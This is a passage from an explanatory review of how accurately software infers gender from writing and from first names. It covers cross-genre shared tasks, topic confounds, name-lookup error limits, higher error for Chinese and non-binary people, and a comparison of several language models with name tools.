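The conversations may simply be poor data. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, by Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, reports that when PAN's organisers reused part of this collection, they removed accounts that looked fake, such as those advertising the same product repeatedly. Chen and colleagues found that the most common topic in the conversations was websites and marketing, and that shoes and handbags came second in nearly every group. Some of the accounts probably belonged to advertisers, whose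 stated gender is of little use to a model. This would lower every score on the conversations, whatever the training data.

The errors on the conversations were also uneven between genders. In a separate test, RoBERTa, trained on part of the English conversations and tested on the rest, misgendered 48% of the men and 34% of the women. It misgendered 63% of the teenage boys, which is worse than random guessing. When trained and tested the same way on the blogs, it misgendered 21% of each gender.

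Age predictions transferred worse than gender predictions. Chen and colleagues sorted people into three age groups: 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. RoBERTa's accuracy was 76% on blogs and 65% on conversations when trained on the same collection. Among classifiers trained on a different collection, the best accuracy was only 40% on blogs and 50% on conversations. Always guessing the most common group would have scored higher, at 43% and 57%. Chen and colleagues count three of the conversation results as successes, but only because they compare them with a baseline below 57%. The mix of ages explains part of the failure. People in the oldest group made up 57% of the conversation test set but only 15% of the blog test set.

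### Contests built to test transfer

Chen and colleagues compared only two collections. Three contests have covered more kinds of writing, with many teams working on the same data. PAN's 2016 contest gave 22 teams tweets for training and tested their models on other kinds of text. In EVALITA 2018, teams tested their models on each of five kinds of Italian writing after training on the other four. The CLIN29 contest did the same with three kinds of Dutch writing. The table shows the best result on each test set, next to the best result from training on the same kind of writing, where one exists.

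| Contest and test set | People or texts tested | Trained on other kinds of writing | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2016, English blogs | 78 | 75.6% | – |
| PAN 2016, Spanish blogs | 56 | 73.2% | – |
| PAN 2016, English social media | 348 | 55.7% | 54.2% |
| PAN 2016, Spanish social media | 64 | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| PAN 2016, Dutch student reviews | 500 | 61.8% | – |
| EVALITA 2018, children's essays | 200 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
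| EVALITA 2018, diaries | 74 | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| EVALITA 2018, tweets | 6,000 | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| EVALITA 2018, journalism | 200 | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| EVALITA 2018, YouTube comments | 4,400 | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| CLIN29, tweets | 10,000 | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| CLIN29, YouTube comments | 4,914 | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| CLIN29, news articles | 1,000 | 55.8% | 68.9% |

The PAN blog scores are weak evidence that a model trained on tweets works elsewhere, because they rest on very few people. The 75.6% for English comes from one team that classified 59 of 78 bloggers correctly. The organisers' random guesses scored 56.4% on the same bloggers, and with so many teams competing, the top score was probably partly luck. The median score among teams that entered both test rounds was 60%. The Spanish social media score is also weak evidence, because the team that achieved it later withdrew, and the next best team scored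 64.1%.

The blogs were longer than the tweets, but they also came from much the same sort of person. Rangel and colleagues report that annotators looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account, and used the same method for blogs. The annotators kept only people they could easily identify, and judged gender from photos and names. Both collections therefore consist of professionals who write under their real names.

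In 2014, other teams trained models on each kind of writing and were scored on the same blogs and social media posts. Their best model got 54.2% on the English social media posts, and a Twitter-trained model got 55.7% in 2016. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there was almost no accuracy to lose in transfer. On the blogs, the Twitter-trained models did better than the earlier ones. Rangel and colleagues caution that different teams took part in the two years, so better methods may account for the improvement. Still, in these tests the kind of writing a model had to label mattered more than whether it had trained on that kind.

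The *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task* reports a similar result. Accuracy averaged over all entries fell only from 55.8% to 53.4% when teams had to train on other kinds of writing. Scores were already low because many test items were a single tweet or comment. The best accuracy for Italian was 86% at an earlier PAN contest, which provided many tweets per user. In the EVALITA task, diaries were the easiest to classify, probably because they are long and written in the first person. Journalism was the hardest, and the organisers suggest that its conventions, and possibly editing, hide the writer's own style.

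The errors were also heavily skewed by gender, which average accuracy doesn't show. When trained on other kinds of writing, nearly all the models labelled almost every piece of journalism as written by a woman and almost every YouTube comment as written by a man. Each test set was half men and half women, so accuracy was close to 50%, about what random guessing would achieve. But random guesses would at least have shown that the groups were roughly equal in size, whereas a researcher who ran one of these models on YouTube comments would conclude that women hardly ever comment.

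*Overview of the Cross-Genre Gender Prediction Shared Task on Dutch at CLIN29* (Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues, 2019) reports an average accuracy of 60.6% for models tested on the kind of writing they were trained on and 53.7% for models tested on a different kind. The winning system fell from 64.9% to 56.3%. The loss was largest on news articles, where the best team's accuracy dropped from 68.9% to 52.6% when it trained on tweets and YouTube comments instead of news. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that tweets and comments have more in common with each other than with journalism. The in-domain accuracy for news may be too high, because only 767 reporters wrote the 3,444 articles and models may have learned to recognise some of them.

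Adding training data from other sources did not help much. The winning team, Vanmassenhove and colleagues, entered a second version that was also trained on Dutch student texts and on tweets from the TwiSty collection. This raised accuracy on news from 53.5% to 55.8% but lowered it on tweets from 57.9% to 55.9%, so the average barely changed.

### Topic as a stand-in for gender

A model trained on labelled text learns whatever distinguishes men's writing from women's in that collection. These are often differences in topic or genre, which depend on the platform as much as on gender.

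A made-up example shows how this produces errors. On a blogging site, 70% of the women and 30% of the men keep diaries, while everyone else posts links to other sites. Diaries are full of words like "I" and "my", so a model trained there learns to label people who use those words as women. With equal numbers of men and women, it is right 70% of the time. On a support forum where 90% of both men and women write about their own lives, the same model labels 90% of everyone as women. It misgenders 10% of the women and 90% of the men, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The EVALITA models may have failed on journalism and YouTube for a similar reason.

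*Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) describes a study of blogs by the linguists Susan Herring and John Paolillo. They found the familiar pattern, in which women used more words that mark personal involvement and men used more words that convey information. But women more often wrote diaries, and men more often wrote blogs that commented on outside links. When Herring and Paolillo compared blogs of the same type, the gender differences in these word classes disappeared.

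Words that indicate gender on one platform may not do so on another. In the blogs that Argamon and colleagues studied, prepositions and determiners such as "the" counted toward a male label. Bamman and colleagues searched 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American users for the words that best separated men from women. Those words included no determiners, and the only prepositions were informal spellings, such as "2" for "to", which men used more.

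Chen and colleagues tested which of 46 measures of style, such as word length, vocabulary, parts of speech and emotional tone, were related to the writer's gender in their two English collections after accounting for age. Of the grammatical measures, only auxiliary verbs (like "have" and "will") and names of people, places and organisations were related to gender in both collections. Longer words were associated with male authors only on the blogs, and adjectives were related to gender only in the conversations.

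Part of this mismatch is probably statistical. The conversation collection had 18 times as many people, so much smaller differences could be statistically significant there. A reversal is more convincing, and the team found one between the English and Spanish conversations, which had equal numbers of people. Women used more adjectives than men in English but fewer in Spanish.

Chen and colleagues used software to sort the English conversations into 100 topics and counted RoBERTa's mistakes in each. The model more often mislabelled men as women when they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women as men when they wrote about games. People whose interests were more common among the other gender were therefore most at risk of being misgendered. Topic was still a weak clue to gender, because men and women in each age group had the same five favourite topics, in a slightly different order.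 On topics that both discussed a lot, such as websites and religion, the model mislabelled many people of both genders.

Tweets about sport show the same effect. In Bamman and colleagues' data, men mentioned named people, products and organisations about 30% more often than women did. Earlier researchers had taken such differences as evidence that men prefer to convey information. However, women who tweeted mainly about sport, politics or technology used names about as often as men who tweeted about those subjects, and more often than men in general, because people writing about these subjects refer to teams and politicians by name. A model that has learned to associate names with men will mislabel many of these women, most often on platforms devoted to such subjects.

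Removing the topics while keeping the style is difficult. Bamman and colleagues point out that "basketball", "bball" and "hoops" refer to the same sport, so the choice among them reflects style as well as topic.

### People who do not write like the average for their gender

Some people would be hard to classify on any platform. Bamman and colleagues trained a classifier on the 10,000 most common words in users' tweets, and it labelled 88.0% of users correctly. Then, after removing enough men to equalize the numbers of men and women, they ignored gender and had a program sort users into 20 groups by the words they used. The program started with random groups and repeatedly moved each person to the group whose average vocabulary was closest to theirs.

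Of the 17 groups large enough to report, 14 were at least 60% male or female, but not all of these followed the average pattern for their main gender. Women as a whole used fewer dictionary words than men and more spellings like "haha" and "lol". The most female group, which was 90% women and often used "hubs" for "husband", showed the opposite pattern. Men swore more than women overall, but both the men and the women in four mostly male groups swore less than the average woman. Two of those groups apparently used Twitter for work in technology and marketing.

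A single set of weights for "male" and "female" words combines the different writing styles within each gender in the proportions found in the training data, and those proportions change on another platform. A model trained mostly on posts by teenage girls who write "yayyy" may do badly on a forum for married women in their fifties, even if they all write in ways common among women their age.

About one man in five (1,242) and one woman in six (1,052) were in a group dominated by the other gender. Some may have been mislabelled, since Bamman and colleagues assigned gender from first names. But errors alone would not explain the link they found between people's writing and the gender of their contacts. On average, 58% of the people with whom a woman exchanged messages were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing the classifier rated most female and 40% for the tenth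 it rated least female. Men showed the same pattern.

This may mean that people adapt their writing to their audience, or that they make friends with people who write as they do. If they adapt, the same woman may write differently on a gaming server and in a parents' group, and a model trained on one can't be expected to work on the other. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that speakers can choose how much to signal their gender, so an average difference between men and women is a poor guide to how a particular woman will write in a particular setting.

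In the Dutch guessing game described in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, 77% of the 181 players who read a 16-year-old boy's tweets thought he was a girl. His tweets were full of hearts and phrases like "loveyou", and his account showed that he mostly talked to female friends. Only 46% of players recognised a 40-year-old woman, who joked about the fall of the Dutch cabinet, as a woman. Players were less sure about older women in general, perhaps because these women's tweets emphasised other parts of their lives.

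The game covered 200 users, with 20 to 40 tweets and about 210 guesses for each. The players' majority vote was wrong about 32 of them. Players can be misled by stereotypes, so their errors alone do not prove that these 32 users wrote unusually. A classifier trained on other Twitter users was also wrong about 21 of the 32. It made 62 errors in all, of which only about ten would have matched the players' errors by chance. So for roughly one user in ten, neither the players nor the classifier found the expected signs of gender in the tweets.

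Some teams collect training data in a way that leaves these users out, which affects how researchers should interpret a drop in accuracy. One early Twitter study, for instance, found its women and men through their links to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* warns that scores on people who display their gender so strongly may not hold for a more random sample. If a model scores 85% on such a group and 65% on a new platform, part of the apparent loss arises because the first score was inflated.

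### How much of the signal carries over

Some trace of gender does seem to survive a change of platform. RoBERTa scored 69% on blogs, well above chance, on a test set of 3,862 people. In the Dutch contest, Vanmassenhove and colleagues' models scored above 50% on all the validation data, including kinds of writing outside their training data. They take this to mean that some general features of language or style help to identify gender. The scores were low, between 53% and 58%, but with thousands of test items they are unlikely to be due to luck.

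The strongest evidence for transfer comes from a later Italian contest. *TAG-it @ EVALITA2020* (Cimino, Dell'Orletta and Nissim, 2020) tested whether models worked on new topics within the same network of discussion forums. Teams trained their models on posts from forums about subjects such as sport, cars, anime and smoking, then predicted the gender of 412 users of gaming and role-playing forums, which were not in the training data. The best model labelled 92.5% correctly, but only 68 of the users were women, so always answering "man" would have scored 83.5%. The average of the F1 scores for men and for women is more informative here, and it was 0.85 for the best model and 0.46 for always answering "man". The best score on forums whose topics had been in the training data was 0.83, so the best models did no worse on new topics.

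Simpler models did lose some accuracy on new topics. A baseline that counted words and character sequences scored 0.68 on familiar topics and 0.62 on new ones. The best entries used UmBERTo, a neural network already trained on a large amount of Italian text. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that such networks transfer better than word counts do. These networks are much smaller than the language models that researchers have since tried on parliamentary speeches and song lyrics.

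The same result may not hold everywhere. Every user had written at least 500 words, all on one platform and in one kind of writing. Italian also has gendered endings, which can reveal a writer's gender equally well in a post about cars and a post about games, while English would have given the model less to rely on. The test also included few women, so a handful of different guesses would have changed the scores.

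Researchers have also tried to build features that depend less on topic, with little success so far. Bleaching had helped models work across languages, but it gave one EVALITA team no clear benefit across kinds of writing. Vanmassenhove and colleagues grouped words with similar meanings and replaced each word with its group's number, so that a model could treat a new word like a familiar one. Using only these numbers, their best simple classifier scored about 53% on each kind of writing it had not trained on, compared with 51.0% to 53.3% using the words themselves.

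More elaborate descriptions of style have not done better. In the 2026 poster *Generalization in Author Profiling*, Meier, Boland and colleagues measured how deeply people nest their sentences, how they connect them (by contrast or cause, for example) and how readable their texts are. On tweets from PAN's 2017 contest, classifiers using these features scored lowest of all the methods tried, and logistic regression on ordinary word frequencies scored highest.

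In a more encouraging experiment from the same poster, Meier and colleagues hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and trained neural networks on what remained, mostly function words and punctuation. Accuracy on the 2017 tweets fell only slightly. Models can evidently find signs of gender without knowing what a text is about, but those signs may not work elsewhere. Koppel and colleagues' program also ignored content words, yet it failed to carry over between fiction and non-fiction.

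Meier and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on data from PAN's 2014 contest and tested it on the 2017 tweets, where it was 68% accurate. They call this striking, given how different the data are. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since tweets were one of the four kinds of writing in the 2014 collection. The winner of the 2017 contest, which trained on that contest's own tweets, reached 82.3% in English.

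Models that identify individual writers seem to lose less accuracy. *GerAV* (2026) tested language models on deciding whether two German texts have the same author. The average F1 score was only 0.06 higher when the training and test texts came from the same domain than when they came from different domains. Giving the models several messages by each person, rather than one, raised accuracy by 0.09. A person can keep the same habits of spelling and punctuation across topics, so a model can compare two texts directly. Inferring gender also requires that most women or most men share those habits, and the tests on blogs, tweets and news articles suggest that they share few of them.

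## Why are names from some countries misread more often?

A tool that infers gender from a name does not use the person's writing, so a change of topic or genre does not affect it. Its accuracy depends on the name, and some names indicate gender much more clearly than others. Tools that get the gender of two or three Europeans in a hundred wrong can do so for one Chinese person in four.

### The limit on any name lookup

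A name lookup uses a table that describes a reference population, a set of people whose names and genders are on record. When researchers keep only one gender label per name, everyone with that name gets whichever gender is more common for it in that population.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) explain in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* why this sets a limit on accuracy. If 77% of the people called Leslie in the reference population are women, the tool labels every Leslie as a woman and misgenders the other 23%. Better software cannot lower that figure, because a tool that receives only first names cannot distinguish one Leslie from another.

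If a share *p* of a name's bearers are women, the lowest possible error for that name, called the Bayes error rate, is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. For a list of people, the limit is the average of these rates across everyone on the list. Suppose 80 people on a list have names that are 99% one gender, and 20 have names that split 60 to 40. The limit is then (80 × 1% + 20 × 40%) / 100, or 8.8%, and almost all of it comes from the 20 people with ambiguous names. The share of ambiguous names on a list therefore matters more than the choice of tool.

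### When the reference population does not match

The limit applies when the reference population resembles the people on the list, and errors can be far higher when it doesn't. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the US and a man's name in Italy. A tool that relies on US records will misgender most Italians called Andrea, even though the name looks unambiguous in those records.

The gender associated with a name can also change over time. *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024) reports that US babies named Leslie were 92% male around 1900 and evenly split around 1950, and have been at least 96% female since 2000. The shift came later among authors in a large computing library, where those named Leslie were mostly men in 1970, about half women by 2005 and mostly women by 2020. A table built from recent births would misgender Leslie Lamport and Leslie Valiant, two men who won computing's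 Turing Award.

Even within one country and one decade, accuracy depends on the mix of men and women on the list. Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, but only 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Suppose the 77% for Leslie comes from a population with equal numbers of men and women, and the name is as common among male and female sociologists as among men and women in general. Then about 94% of the Leslies in the first section would be women, compared with 62% in the second. The tool would label every Leslie a woman, misgendering 6% of them in the first section and 38% in the second.

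Some tools try to correct for origin by using the surname. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, tested several services on the names Andrea Schmidt and Andrea Bocelli. NamSor and NameAPI, which process surnames, returned the expected results, female for Schmidt and male for Bocelli. Genderize.io and Gender API used only first names, so they could not tell the two apart. Reference data also varied in quality. Genderize.io collects its names from social networks and returned a gender even for the words "with" and "I".

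### How close tools come to the limit

Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, tried to build the best possible lookup from public data. They combined 36 sources, including US baby names and a database of Olympic athletes. The combined data cover more than 150 countries and 500,000 names.

The sources sometimes disagree, so the method estimates how much to trust each one. Each source labels a name female or male, and its competence is the probability that its label matches the consensus. The program first sets every competence to 0.9. Suppose two sources label a name female and a third labels it male. If the consensus is female, the probability of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If the consensus is male, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that the consensus is female is therefore 0.081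 / (0.081 + 0.009), or 90%.

The program then recalculates each source's competence as its average agreement with these probabilities over all names. If the third source often disagrees and its competence falls to 0.6, the probability for this name rises to 98%. The program repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. It doesn't need a list of people whose gender is already known.

Van Buskirk and colleagues tested the method on three sets of researchers, about 23,000 people in all. It agreed with the recorded gender for around 96% of those it labelled. Survey answers supplied the labels in one set, and the other two relied mostly on web searches, photos and personal knowledge. The results depended heavily on the type of name:

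| Type of name | Examples | Share of people | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% one gender, common in the data | Anita, Jose | 76–88% | about 99% |
| At least 90% one gender, rare in the data | – | 2–4% | about 93% |
| Gender depends on country or decade | Andrea, Alexis | 5–9% | 78–85% |
| Weak link to either gender | Kim, Akira | 4–8% | about 70% |
| Missing from the data | – | 1–3% | – |

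They compared the weighted combination of 36 sources with four paid services on one of the three sets. All five methods were correct for 94% to 95% of the people they labelled, and the small differences came mostly from how many rare names each one attempted. The weighting added almost nothing, since a plain average of the sources did just as well on two sets and 0.2% worse on the third. Using many sources mattered much more, as US baby names alone labelled only 82.1% of the people in that set, with 93.1% of the labels correct. *Inferring gender from first names* (2024), a test on authors of many nationalities, similarly reports that Genderize.io labelled 96.6% correctly, while the R package "gender" did so for between 79.8% and 85.7%, depending on which US records it used.

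Van Buskirk and colleagues also looked for ways to improve accuracy and found few. Guessing each person's country from the full name and using only that country's records changed few labels and gave no consistent improvement. For names missing from their data, NamSor did about as well as labelling everyone a man. They conclude that name-based tools are already close to the Bayes error rate.

That conclusion is convincing for the lists they tested, where most names were common and strongly gendered. It is less reassuring for other lists, because the limit is much worse for some groups. In the set they used for the comparison with the paid services, 47% of people with apparently Chinese names had a name that was weakly gendered or missing from the data, compared with 5% of people with apparently English names.

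### Errors by region

Santamaría and Mihaljević measured this difference on 5,779 scientific authors, whose gender earlier researchers had mostly found through web searches. They ran the names through five tools in December 2017 and used NamSor to guess where each name came from. A newer benchmark, *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), has better labels because it takes the gender and nationality of 11,999 marathon finishers from 2025 race results. The table shows the share of people whom each tool misgendered or left without a label.

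| Tool | European names, 2017 | Asian names, 2017 | European runners, 2026 | Asian runners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 2.7% | 34.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gender API | 2.8% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| Genderize.io | 5.1% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

NamSor and Genderize.io seem to have improved on Asian names, but much of the change comes from labelling more of them. In 2017, NamSor left many Asian names unlabelled and misgendered 9.0% of those it did label. In 2026 it labelled every runner, so its entire 12.8% error rate was misgendering. The two groups of people are different, so this doesn't prove that NamSor now misgenders more Asian people, but it does show that total error can fall while misgendering rises.

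Error rates also vary a lot within Asia. NamSor's error was 23.3% for runners from China and 10.8% for those from South Korea. For the Chinese runners, the error was 26.0% for Genderize.io and 27.8% for Gender API. When Sebo and colleagues left out all Asian runners, NamSor's overall error dropped from 4.8% to 0.7%. There is little evidence on African names. Gender API missed 5.4% of them in 2017, in a sample of only 334, and 28.1% of the Ethiopian runners in 2026.

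Some of the error for Asian runners may come from the way the study split names. The Shanghai and Tokyo results listed each full name on a single line, and the researchers treated the first word as the first name. The surname usually comes first in Chinese and Japanese names, so if the results followed that order, the tools were often guessing gender from surnames.

A test on a mostly Western population would not reveal these differences between countries. *Performance of gender detection tools* (Sebo, 2021) tested tools on the names of 6,131 doctors in Switzerland, and Gender API and NamSor each missed only about 2% of them. Using that figure for a worldwide list of authors will understate the error several times over.

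Giving the tool a person's country helps only a little. In the marathon data, it cut Gender API's error from 8.7% to 7.5% and left NamSor's almost unchanged. When Sebo and colleagues kept only the labels to which NamSor gave at least 90% confidence, misgendering among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but more than a fifth of all runners were left without a label. Asian runners were the most likely to be left unlabelled.

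### Chinese names in the Latin alphabet

Chinese given names often signal gender, but the signal is in the characters. Complexity Science Hub's *This is Not My Gender* gives the example of a character pronounced *jiàn*, meaning strong or healthy, which is common in men's names. The characters are not a perfect guide. For example, the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin is a man, but his given name uses characters more common in women's names. *For the Underrepresented in Gender Bias Research* (2023) found that in 1.75% of names, two characters associated with one gender form a name associated with the other.

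Scientific journals usually print Chinese names in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Many characters share a sound, so many names that differ in characters have the same Pinyin spelling. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) counts 560,706 different given names in characters in records of 58 million people, but only 65,971 Pinyin spellings, or about 8.5 names for each spelling.

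In a made-up example, one Chinese name belongs to 900 men and 100 women, and another belongs to 100 men and 900 women. A lookup by characters misgenders 10% of these people. If both names have the same Pinyin spelling, a lookup by Pinyin finds 1,000 men and 1,000 women and misgenders half of them.

Sebo (2022), in *How accurate are gender detection tools*, tested three tools on 20,000 Pinyin names. When unlabelled names were counted as errors, NamSor was wrong on 53% of the names, Gender API on 65% and Wiki-Gendersort, a free tool, on 90%. Among only the names they labelled, NamSor and Gender API were still wrong on about 41% and 42%. About 60% of the names on the list were men's, so labelling every name as a man's would have been slightly more accurate.

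The test was unusually hard because more than half of the database's 20,000 entries were names listed once for women and once for men, so a tool had to get one of the two wrong. After Sebo removed these names, the error on labelled names fell to 29% for NamSor and 25% for Gender API, which was still no better than always answering "man". The tools' confidence scores were little help in spotting errors. Gender API's scores averaged 83% for correct labels and 81% for wrong ones.

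Even people who know the language seem to have trouble telling gender from romanised East Asian names. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, asked 1,500 people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to pick scholars from a list of names for an advertising campaign. Some participants learned what share of their first picks were women, which was meant to nudge them to choose another woman. Among Chinese and South Korean participants, this raised the share who then chose a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%, but the share who chose an East Asian woman only from 8.1% to 9.0%. This suggests that they could not tell from the romanised names which East Asian scholars were women, though the evidence is indirect, since people may pick a scholar for many reasons.

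### A test on 10,000 Chinese names

Pipal and colleagues provide the most detailed measurement of how much of the error comes from the spelling and how much from the tool. They used records of about 30 million people who held shares in Chinese companies, which give the number of men and women with each Pinyin given name. They kept names with at least ten bearers and drew 2,500 from each of four groups, based on the share of bearers who were women: more than 80%, 50% to 80%, 20% to 50%, and less than 20%. Half of the sample is therefore ambiguous names by design, so the results do not describe Chinese people in general.

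The team scored each tool on agreement and individual accuracy. Agreement is the share of labelled names for which the tool returned the majority gender, so a perfect tool could reach 100%. Individual accuracy is the chance that the label is right for a randomly chosen person with that name. If 70% of the people with a name are women, the label "woman" matches the majority but is right for only 70% of them. Individual accuracy therefore cannot exceed the average share of the majority gender among the names that a tool labelled.

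| Tool | Coverage | Agreement with majority gender | Individual accuracy | Ceiling on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| R package "gender" | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 84.2% |

The last three are language models, from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. The highest possible accuracy across all 10,000 names is 79.7%, so even a tool with perfect records would misgender about one person in five. Genderize.io misgendered 35.2% of the bearers of the names it labelled. Spelling accounts for 21 percentage points of that error, and the tool's own data for the other 14. Better data on Chinese names could therefore help, but more than half of the error would remain.

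Common names are easier to classify. When Pipal and colleagues counted each name once for every person who had it, Genderize.io's agreement rose from 70.4% to 84.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 97.6%. The ceiling for the whole sample rose only from 79.7% to 80.6%.

The language models agreed with the majority gender more often than Genderize.io partly because they answered "Unknown" for most names. Among the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each agreed with the majority 85.4% of the time, so Haiku's advantage came entirely from which names it labelled. Gemini kept some of its lead on the 2,308 names that both it and Genderize.io labelled, agreeing with the majority on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.9% for Genderize.io.

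Genderize.io, by contrast, labelled ambiguous names more often than clear ones. It returned a gender for 83.4% of the names whose bearers split more evenly than 60 to 40, and for 76.6% of the names that were more than 80% one gender. On the most ambiguous names, every tool's individual accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.0%, little better than chance. On the clearest names, Gemini agreed with the majority gender 95.7% of the time and Genderize.io 80.5%, though Gemini labelled only 36.8% of them.

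Caution also led the language models to identify fewer women's names. Of the names that belong mostly to women, Genderize.io labelled 61.6% as female, Gemini 40.8% and Haiku 10.4%. Of the names Haiku labelled as female, 91.7% belong mostly to women, compared with 69.2% for Genderize.io.

Pipal and colleagues tried to improve each tool's results. Setting Genderize.io's country option to China raised its agreement from 70.4% to 73.7% but cut its coverage from 79.3% to 50.0%. In a trial on 200 names, they asked the language models which gender a Pinyin name was more commonly associated with, instead of asking for an author's likely gender. With this prompt, Haiku labelled every name, but only 55% of its labels were correct.

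The language models also failed to label most of the 2,069 names for which Genderize.io returned nothing. Gemini labelled about a quarter of them, with 87.7% agreement, and Haiku labelled 4.2%.

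## Which groups of people are misclassified most often?

Non-binary people are misclassified most often, because nearly every tool can output only "man" or "woman". Whether men or women are misgendered more often depends on the tool and the data. Tools that use names or faces have usually misgendered women more often, but the text tools in the largest audit so far misgendered men more often. Some narrower groups are misclassified much more often than men or women overall, notably Chinese women by name tools and darker-skinned women by face tools.

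### Names

Most tests of name tools rely on web searches or photos for people's gender, but Lockhart and colleagues asked people directly. They emailed a survey to 139,882 addresses of authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people took part. They asked for each person's current gender, with "man", "woman", "non-binary" and a write-in answer as options. They asked separately whether the person was transgender, so someone could report being transgender and also a woman or non-binary.

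The team ran the authors' published names through four tools and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the person's own answer. Genderize.io, the most popular tool, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it labelled, and the R package "gender" for 4.4%. Genderize.io's errors were very uneven:

| Group | Share misgendered |
|---|---|
| Men | about 2% |
| Women | about 7% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
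| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

Lockhart and colleagues report that the tool was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. That ratio and the overall error rate imply error rates of 7% for women and 2% for men. The 139 non-binary scholars were less than 1% of the people it labelled but accounted for about one in six errors.

The other three tools showed the same general pattern, and large gaps between groups remained when the team kept only labels with at least 99% confidence. Only 14% of the people they emailed responded, and the overall error rate would change with a different mix of people. Lockhart and colleagues expect the error rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to change less in other samples.

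Genderize.io misgendered transgender scholars mostly because it failed to recognise non-binary people. It misgendered about 55 of the 97 transgender people in the test, and 92% of those 55 (about 51) were also non-binary. That leaves about four errors among some 45 transgender men and women, or roughly one in ten. This is not far from the 7% for women in general, although four people are too few for a reliable rate.

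The same overlap raises the error rates of other groups. Non-binary people made up 60% of the misgendered people with disabilities and 52% of the misgendered gay people. Genderize.io also did much worse on people who described themselves as queer or pansexual than on gay or bisexual people. But overlap does not explain everything, because even among cisgender (not transgender) people, the tool misgendered those with disabilities 60% more often than those without. The survey cannot show why.

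The tool also made errors on people who had changed their first name, misgendering 1% of the men, 9% of the women and 69% of the transgender people.

Chinese names lose information in Latin spelling, which explains why errors are common for Chinese scholars but not why most of the people misgendered are women. A likely reason is that a tool must still guess when a spelling reveals little, and it guesses "man" more often. If it labels 70% of people with uninformative names as men, it will misgender 70% of the women with such names and 30% of the men. Lockhart and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results for two groups whose languages lose their tones in Latin spelling. Women were 76% of the misgendered Chinese scholars and 88% of the misgendered Vietnamese scholars.

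Among Japanese scholars, women were only 46% of those misgendered, an exception that Lockhart and colleagues note but do not explain. This is a share of errors, so women's error rate could still have been higher than men's. If three in ten of the Japanese scholars were women, for example, it would have been about twice as high. The survey also had only about 250 Japanese scholars, and Genderize.io misgendered them much less often than Chinese scholars, so a few people could have shifted the percentage. If the pattern really is different for Japanese names, one plausible reason is that Japanese is not a tonal language. Its names may keep more of their gender signal in Latin letters, so the tool has to guess less often.

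The group misclassified most often also depends on the trait a tool infers. Lockhart and colleagues tested four race tools on the same survey. The most accurate, predictrace, misclassified fewer than 10% of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, the groups whose gender Genderize.io often got wrong. It misclassified between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars. Black and White people in the United States share many names, a legacy of slavery, so names often don't distinguish them. Men and women had nearly the same error rate for race.

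Genderize.io appears to have been less accurate for men than for women in one recent check. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), a study of gender inequality among highly cited scientists, used only labels with a probability of at least 90%. The author reviewed 300 scientists by hand and could determine the gender of 259. Genderize.io had labelled 97.1% of the women correctly, but only 81.8% of the men.

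The reversal probably comes from how the sample was chosen. Those percentages correspond to 102 of 105 women and 126 of 154 men, so about 41% of the people checked were women, whereas the tool had labelled only 20.7% of the full list as women. The author seems to have checked about as many people labelled as women as people labelled as men, which would overrepresent men mislabelled as women. Of the 130 people checked who were labelled as women, 28 were men, and of the 129 labelled as men, three were women. If the same proportions hold for all 347,193 scientists the tool labelled, it misgendered about 5% of the men and 10% of the women, which is the usual pattern.

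### Non-binary people and two-label tools

The tools' design causes the 100% error rate for non-binary people, and better data of the usual kind would not lower it. Name tools draw on records such as US birth registrations, and Lockhart and colleagues point out that US federal birth statistics list no babies as non-binary. Parents also usually chose a non-binary scholar's first name with a boy or a girl in mind.

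Reporting gender as a probability does not solve the problem for non-binary people either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that M3 does not support non-binary identities, but note that it scores gender on a continuous scale. A score near the middle reflects uncertainty between man and woman and is not evidence that someone is non-binary. A non-binary person called Anita would probably get a score close to the female end.

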